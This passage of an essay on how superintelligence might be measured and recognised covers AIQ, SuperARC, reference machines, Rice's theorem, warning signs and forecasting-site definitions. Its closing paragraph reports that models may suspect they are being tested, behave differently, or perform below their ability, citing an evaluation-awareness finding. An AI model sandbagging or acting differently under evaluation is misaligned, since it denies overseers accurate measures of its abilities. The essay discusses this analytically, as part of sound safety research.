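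Examiners can use AIQ without understanding its questions. Legg and Veness looked at some of the environments, which are programs, and found many of those about 30 symbols long "quite incomprehensible", but the programs could still produce rewards. Examiners could therefore generate environments that no person could master and compare machines in them. Yet the published ranking includes no people, so it does not show where the human range lies. AIQ did put a familiar set of programs in the expected order, but this is a modest success, since the other test also gave sensible results for Q-learning until its researchers compared Q-learning with people.

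### SuperARC

A more recent proposal, announced in King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), also aims to avoid human-focused assumptions. In the full paper, *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues argue that compressing data and predicting it are mathematically equivalent. Someone who finds a short program that produces the data so far has found its rule, and can run the program further to see what comes next.

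In the main scored test, language models get 100 short sequences of 0s and 1s and have to give a formula that reproduces each one. A correct answer may contain a real rule, list the positions of the 1s, or simply copy the sequence. The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100,

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of answers of these three types. Each δ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well answers of that type compress the sequences. A model that always finds an ideal rule scores 1, while one that always copies can score at most 0.01.

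| System | What it did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own method | Finds short programs, by design | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | Always listed the positions | 0.042 |
| ChatGPT-4o-Mini | Always copied | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Always wrong | 0.000 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Always wrong | 0.000 |

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models are far from superintelligence and that newer versions have often become worse at basic reasoning. The zeros are weak evidence for this. Any of these models could have scored about 0.008 by copying a short sequence, so they presumably tried to find a real rule and got it wrong, which scores lower than copying. Copying may even be the best answer in some cases. By the counting argument, most sequences have no program much shorter than themselves, so if some of the 100 had no pattern, even a perfect machine would score almost zero on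 them.

The perfect score is also hard to interpret. The researchers measured compression with the same method that came first, and that method would be useless at negotiating or designing a bridge. They acknowledge that a system could excel at SuperARC without common sense or social intelligence, which limits what a high score could show. The success of a specialised method also recalls that of Q-learning. The models scored higher when the test included sequences of ordinary whole numbers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues thought the models had memorised familiar sequences, and left those results out of the main ranking. They may be right, but this means the scores depend heavily on which sequences the researchers think are fair.

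### The choice of reference machine

The toy calculation also shows how much a ranking can depend on the reference machine. Suppose another machine has a built-in instruction for the board game, so that describing the game takes 2 bits and describing the button that always gives a reward takes 8. The rewards stay the same, but the learner's total falls to 0.0785 and the game program's rises to 0.2832. Both machines are universal, meaning that each can run any program using a translator. A translator of 100 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

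Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that for any agent a computer can run, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost the maximum. The choice of reference machine can also make even AIXI behave stupidly. For example, the machine might give nearly all the weight to a world in which any action except doing nothing leads to zero reward forever. AIXI would then do nothing, and so would never discover that it lived in a different world.

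Legg and Veness accept that some reference machines are bad but expect simple, natural ones to give sensible results. They changed the number of symbols available to the programs and reversed the order of the observation and the reward, and the results stayed qualitatively the same. They acknowledge that these were small changes to a single language. A language built around lists would favour agents that are good with lists, and one built around logical rules would favour different agents. People must also still decide which machines count as simple and natural, although the requirement rules out a machine designed to make a favourite program win.

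### Whether simple tasks deserve the most weight

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues point out that if an environment has a complexity of 1 bit, it accounts for half of a random sample. They also describe one agent that solves every problem below 20 bits of complexity and none above, and another that does reasonably well on all problems. The measure may favour the first agent, which is not clearly more intelligent. A world with markets, governments and eight billion people would take an enormous program to describe, so success in that particular world would add almost nothing to an agent's score.

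Part of the answer is that each complex environment has little weight, but together they can have a lot. In Legg and Veness's sample, about 60% of the programs had more than 10 symbols. An agent that does well across thousands of complex environments would therefore score considerably higher, and could probably learn about markets too.

Complexity is also different from difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with elaborate rules that always pays the maximum, so even an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score. Giving more weight to complex environments would not help if many of them were like this. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe exclude environments where actions make no difference and then match difficulty to the subject, which seems a better remedy.

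Legg and Veness suggest another solution, which is to use a reference machine that resembles the real world, so that common challenges count for more than rare ones. This would make the scores more relevant to people. But somebody would have to decide what the real world is like and build a simulation of it, and those decisions would bring back much of the human judgment the measure was meant to avoid.

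### One quantity or many

All these measures produce a single number, but some critics deny that intelligence is a single quantity. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017 that it has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. One of his examples is the squirrel, which can remember where it buried thousands of acorns. Kelly's claim goes further than Brock's request that people specify which abilities they mean.

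The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel describe AI as "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They accept a definition of general intelligence very close to Legg and Hutter's informal one, but deny that anyone can reduce general intelligence to one number without making arbitrary choices. They conclude that neither a silly mistake nor an excellent result on one kind of task is enough to show whether a system has great general ability.

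Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, instead describe a continuum of machine intelligence that runs through human-level AI and superintelligence to "Universal AI", the theoretical optimum that AIXI represents. They precisely define the average that rises along this continuum, and its endpoint is well understood. They too expect real systems to remain uneven, so the two sides disagree more about whether the average means much than about what machines will be like.

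If one machine is better than another at everything, we can rank them without agreeing on how to average their scores. In the toy example, suppose a third agent earns 0.95, 0.9 and 1.0 in the three environments. It beats the learner in all of them, and it beats the game program in two and ties in the third. Its total is higher than theirs whatever the weights, so the choice of reference machine cannot change the ranking. Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions, but a machine that is ahead on all of them is still more intelligent, just as a box that is longer, wider and taller than another is bigger.

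Most definitions of superintelligence allow a few exceptions, but these need not matter much. If a machine leads people by half a point on 999 tasks and trails by half a point on one, people have the higher weighted average only if that one task has more than half of the total weight. Very few sensible weightings would give it that much.

When a system is much better at some tasks than others, its overall result depends on how the tasks are weighted, as it did for the learner and the game program. This is why GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could be nearly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index but far apart on Epoch's own work. For such systems, separate scores are more informative than an average. Even if a machine leads on every task, examiners would need a common scale to measure how far ahead it is.

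### What no procedure can decide

Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science, may seem to make all such testing hopeless. It concerns properties of what a program does, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Superintelligence, defined by performance, is a property of this kind, provided that a superintelligent program is possible.

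The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program ever stops. Let S be a superintelligent program and P any other program. Somebody could write a third program, Q, that runs P and then, if P stops, behaves exactly like S. If P never stops, Q never gets past running it, so Q is superintelligent exactly when P stops. A procedure that could recognise every superintelligence could therefore also tell whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

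The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every possible program, but it does not prevent people from reaching a justified conclusion about a particular one. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops, but anyone can see that a program whose only instruction is to print the number 7 will stop. An examiner assessing a particular machine does not need a method that also works for Q.

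Setting a deadline removes much of the remaining difficulty. If people can check the solution to a problem, they need to wait only a week to find out whether a machine solves it within a week. If P takes a million years to stop, Q is superintelligent in the mathematical sense, but it would fail any week-long test and be of little use.

A finite number of tests still cannot prove what a machine would do on all other tasks, but it can provide strong evidence. If a machine solves all of 300 tasks that examiners have drawn at random, they can be about 95% confident that it would fail no more than 1% of the tasks they could have drawn. This reasoning applies only to the range of tasks they drew from, and only if the machine behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

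## Whether people would notice in time

A test result has no effect until people act on it, and people often wait to see whether others will act first. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. At that rate, at least one student in a group of three would report it about 98% of the time if each decided independently, but someone reported it in only three of the eight groups. Of the students who sat with two actors pretending not to care, 10% reported it.

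### Smoke without an alarm

*There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) uses the experiment to explain what a fire alarm is for. Each student tried to look calm, and took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. A ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, but everyone who hears it knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky argues that there will be many signs of advanced AI but none that works like an alarm, because people will be able to dispute every sign until the machine exists.

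Even inventors can misjudge how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so they do not show how often experts are wrong. A reader of his essay suggested why such mistakes are hard to avoid. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 always expects to need 20 more rolls, even just before the last one. If breakthroughs arrive in a similar way, they will seem equally distant until they happen.

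Yudkowsky also predicted in the essay that it would become socially acceptable to say AGI was ten years away only very shortly before it arrived. That prediction has held up less well. In October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system, from about 1,900 forecasters, was November 2030. Either AGI is very close, or people are less embarrassed to make such forecasts than Yudkowsky expected.

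### Discounting each feat

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks the signs have already appeared. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he writes that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues would have agreed they should worry if AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites, and solved major mathematical problems, perhaps even one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Millennium Problems. Aaronson wrote in September, after OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems. He complains of a "shell game" in which people say they never doubted the latest feat, then name another that would really change their minds.

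Aaronson proposes asking whether, if somebody had shown you this month's news twenty years ago, you would have agreed that it looked like the start of runaway AI progress. His own answer is yes. The question is useful because it stops standards from drifting unnoticed. But it relies on the judgment of people who knew less about how machines would do these things. Somebody in 1977 who was shown the news of Deep Blue's 1997 victory might have drawn the same conclusion, and would have been wrong. Aaronson is also recalling the old standards now that he knows which signs came true.

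Yudkowsky, who is very worried about AI, gives a good defence of partly discounting machines' impressive feats. The first ones they achieve tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Suppose people name 20 feats that seem to require general intelligence, and each has a 10% chance of being achievable by some narrow trick. There is then an 88% chance that a trick exists for at least one, and machines will probably achieve that one early. Deep Blue mostly showed that a program could play superb chess using methods that don't carry over to other tasks. Yudkowsky gave AlphaGo more weight because its learning methods were fairly general.

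People who discount each feat separately can miss the combined evidence. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that AGI is near, then sees five feats, each 1.5 times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. If the feats are independent evidence, the chance should rise to about 46%. Someone who finds each feat unimpressive and returns to 10% before judging the next will never go above about 14%. But if a single new technique produced all five, they provide little more evidence than one feat, and the chance should rise only to about 14%.

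### Naming the signs in advance

Researchers could commit to particular signs beforehand to prevent people from changing their standards afterwards. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni has proposed such signs, which he calls "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of gas. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the objection that canaries help only if they collapse long before AGI arrives. Even an accurate sign would be nearly useless if it came only a month before AGI.

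Experts also find it hard to name good signs. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers for the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was confident that no system would reach 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best result was then between 50% and 60%, and within months a new one reached about 70%. (Nine years after the essay, Aaronson mentions that he still unloads his own dishwasher.)

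People can name a sign in advance without understanding it. Some people named victory over the world chess champion as a sign, and they were wrong about what it would take. A more informative commitment would also state what should happen next. For example, researchers could agree that if a machine proves a certain theorem, similar methods should produce a useful result in chemistry within a year, and that otherwise they will treat the proof as a narrow success.

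People could also decide on the response in advance. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay points out that people leave when they hear a fire alarm partly because schools have drilled them to. A government could similarly pick a sign and require AI companies to report on their unreleased systems within 30 days of its appearance. Officials could then act without first agreeing on what the sign means.

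### The Riemann hypothesis as a sign

The Riemann hypothesis is also a Millennium Problem. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky says that people had named it as a warning sign more often than any other challenge over the past three decades. He thinks this answers the usual reason for discounting AI's successes, which is that AI may have solved famous problems that happened to suit it. That doubt was reasonable after earlier successes, but people had chosen the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone knew how a machine would solve it.

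Yudkowsky expects the methods to work for anything with a definite test, including the design of better AI. He compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Such uranium is not weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce material that is. Knudsen (2026) reports in *KI løste matematikkens «hellige gral»* that Meta's AI chief also thinks the technology has reached a critical point.

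Gary Marcus, by contrast, doubted that the success would carry over to fields where a computer cannot check each step. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that AI research has tests of its own. People had agreed that a proof would be a sign, but not on what it would indicate. Marcus and Yudkowsky could both be right, since a machine might become superb at improving AI and remain mediocre at running a hospital.

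Hardly anyone expected the solution so soon. In July, forecasters on Metaculus expected it in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected it in about 2035. Mowshowitz notes that many of them do not keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. According to Alpöge's timeline, the proof was finished on November 16, four days before he released it, so during those days forecasters were still predicting a solution about nine years away when one already existed.

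Claude did no better when a user asked for the chance that such an effort would succeed within a 40-day window. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". It later recognised that its biggest mistake was ignoring the possibility that someone was asking because the proof already existed.

Opinion then swung the other way. On prediction markets, the estimated chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. (The problem asks whether every question whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.) Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the change an overreaction. Traders had seen one proof of a different theorem and had no established way to work out what it implied for P versus NP.

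### How forecasting sites define superintelligence

Forecasting sites have to write down what would count as superintelligence, so their rules are among the most specific available. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), the Metaculus user casens asks how long will pass between the first weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. To qualify as superintelligent, an AI must be able to match or outperform the best humans in the relevant field at any task humans could do in 2021. The examples include professional sport, cooking, psychotherapy, art, software design and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

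The AI can do the tasks itself or design other systems to do them, so one robot may play football while another performs surgery. An AI that lacks an ability still qualifies if it can learn or invent that ability in less than seven days, with internet access and computing power similar to what other AIs of the time have.

These rules are stricter than most definitions because a machine that settled every open question in mathematics would still fail if it could not produce a robot footballer within a week. They are also looser, because a machine would pass if it merely tied with the best human at everything, although it would not greatly exceed anyone in their own field.

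The period in the question also starts with an event that people may dispute. Metaculus defines weak AGI as a system that can pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to seem human in conversation, and complete three narrow tasks. A commenter on *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* thinks a system that is clearly not generally intelligent could meet these conditions. If people can't agree on when weak AGI arrived, the question might never get a clear answer, even after superintelligence exists.

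That discussion followed the offer of a $10,000 bet that the question would not resolve by the end of 2028. Another commenter explained that somebody who expected superintelligence sooner might refuse the bet if they also expected it to be a disaster, because they could not count on enjoying the winnings. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that people do not believe their own forecasts.

The forecasts are not very consistent with one another either. In October, the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027 for weak AGI, with superintelligence 28 months later, in about January 2030. But the median for the first general AI system was November 2030. According to *Forecasting AGI* (2025), a general system has to meet targets on tests of academic knowledge, programming and robotics. A machine that matched the best humans at every task would meet them, so superintelligence should not come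 before a general system. Adding medians gives only an approximate date, and different groups of people answered the three questions, but the comparison suggests that few forecasters had checked their answers against one another.

Only Metaculus's administrators can decide a disputed case. Metaculus's *FAQ* says that they resolve a question as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annul it if the facts are clear but the question does not fit them. In both cases, no forecaster gets a score. One question asked whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv by the end of 2022. Some troops probably did, but the administrators found no clear evidence of the number. Another asked when a fusion reactor would reach ignition, but researchers used that word in different ways. A question about superintelligence could fail for either reason, since a company may keep the decisive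 results secret and experts may disagree about what the results mean.

The prediction site Manifold uses a monthly poll to let its users decide whether weak AGI exists, and runs a similar poll on superintelligence. Neither poll defines its main term. When the market that uses these polls opened in 2024, a third of respondents already believed that weak AGI existed. The polls are a poor measure of what machines can do, but a published majority would work partly like a fire alarm, because everyone could see what the others thought.

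Other markets depend on a company's announcement. In early 2025, traders gave about a 25% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI that year. *Forecasting AGI* warns that announcing AGI is different from achieving it, and that a company might announce it for publicity.

### Who was wrong about AI, and in which direction

In late October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table gives some of the forecasts.

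| Forecast | Who made it | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
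| AI solves an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Problem | Median of more than 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

These errors are closer to one large mistake than to five separate ones. Progress sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. It did, but Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who guessed wrong about the pace would have been wrong about most of the table.

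More prominent predictions were often too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among the five prominent forecasts it had settled by August. One of the misses was the forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Todd estimates 70% to 90%. These results are compatible with Todd's, since a forecast that is too early can still be closer than one that is decades too late.

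The public would have had trouble telling which forecasters to trust. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics, and Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy". People who watched the economy would have seen even less, because AI had no large effect on GDP or employment by this point, as Todd and most others had expected. A society that waits for such effects could therefore miss a great deal of progress in AI's abilities.

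### The costs of the two errors

People can declare a machine superintelligent too early, or fail to notice when one is. A health ministry that wrongly judged a machine superintelligent because of its mathematics might let it overrule doctors on cases it handles badly. Governments might pay for unnecessary emergency measures, and then nobody might believe the next warning. If people failed to notice a superintelligent machine, they might guard it poorly, give it access to important systems, and keep relying on examiners who could no longer judge its work. Some of the resulting damage could be irreversible.

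How much evidence people should demand depends on these costs. Let p be the probability that the machine is superintelligent, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing it. A precaution that prevents the loss M is worth taking if

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + M).

If failing to recognise a superintelligent machine would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, a precaution is worthwhile whenever the probability that the machine is superintelligent exceeds 1%. If the two harms are equal, the probability has to exceed 50%. Nobody knows the real harms, but they clearly differ from one decision to another. Better security and an outside inspection are small burdens compared with what they might prevent, so weak evidence can justify them. Following a machine's advice against the judgment of every human expert requires much stronger evidence, because it could be disastrous if the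 machine is only mediocre. A government could therefore sensibly guard a machine as if it were superintelligent before it has enough evidence to trust the machine's advice over that of experts.

### Why people might miss it

The public cannot test the strongest systems, because developers use new models internally before releasing them. Yudkowsky points out that progress depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else judges from average knowledge. When Fermi's reactor started in a squash court at the University of Chicago, most physicists outside the project had no way of knowing. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that the Riemann proof came from an unreleased model, so outsiders who had tested every public model that week could still have missed what AI could do.

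People may also credit a machine's work to the person who used it. Williams's headline credits an Anthropic mathematician with solving the problem, Knudsen's credits AI, and Mowshowitz's names both. Alpöge publicly described what Claude had contributed, but an employee who hands in an excellent report written with a machine's help has little reason to do the same. If thousands of employees used one very capable system, their managers might conclude only that their staff had improved.

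Low scores can mislead examiners as well. Häggström attributes the Riemann proof to "judicious and patient prompting". A less skilled or patient user might have got nothing from the same model, and an examiner who saw only that attempt would have recorded a failure. Although a verified solution shows that a system could solve the problem with whatever help it had, a failure may only show that nobody had prompted the system in the right way.

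A system may also perform below its ability on a test. Models often suspect that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a system behaves as its developers intend. This result does not show that the model held anything back, and the evaluation did not measure intelligence. But a low score is good evidence of low ability only if the system was trying to do well, and examiners cannot assume that it was.
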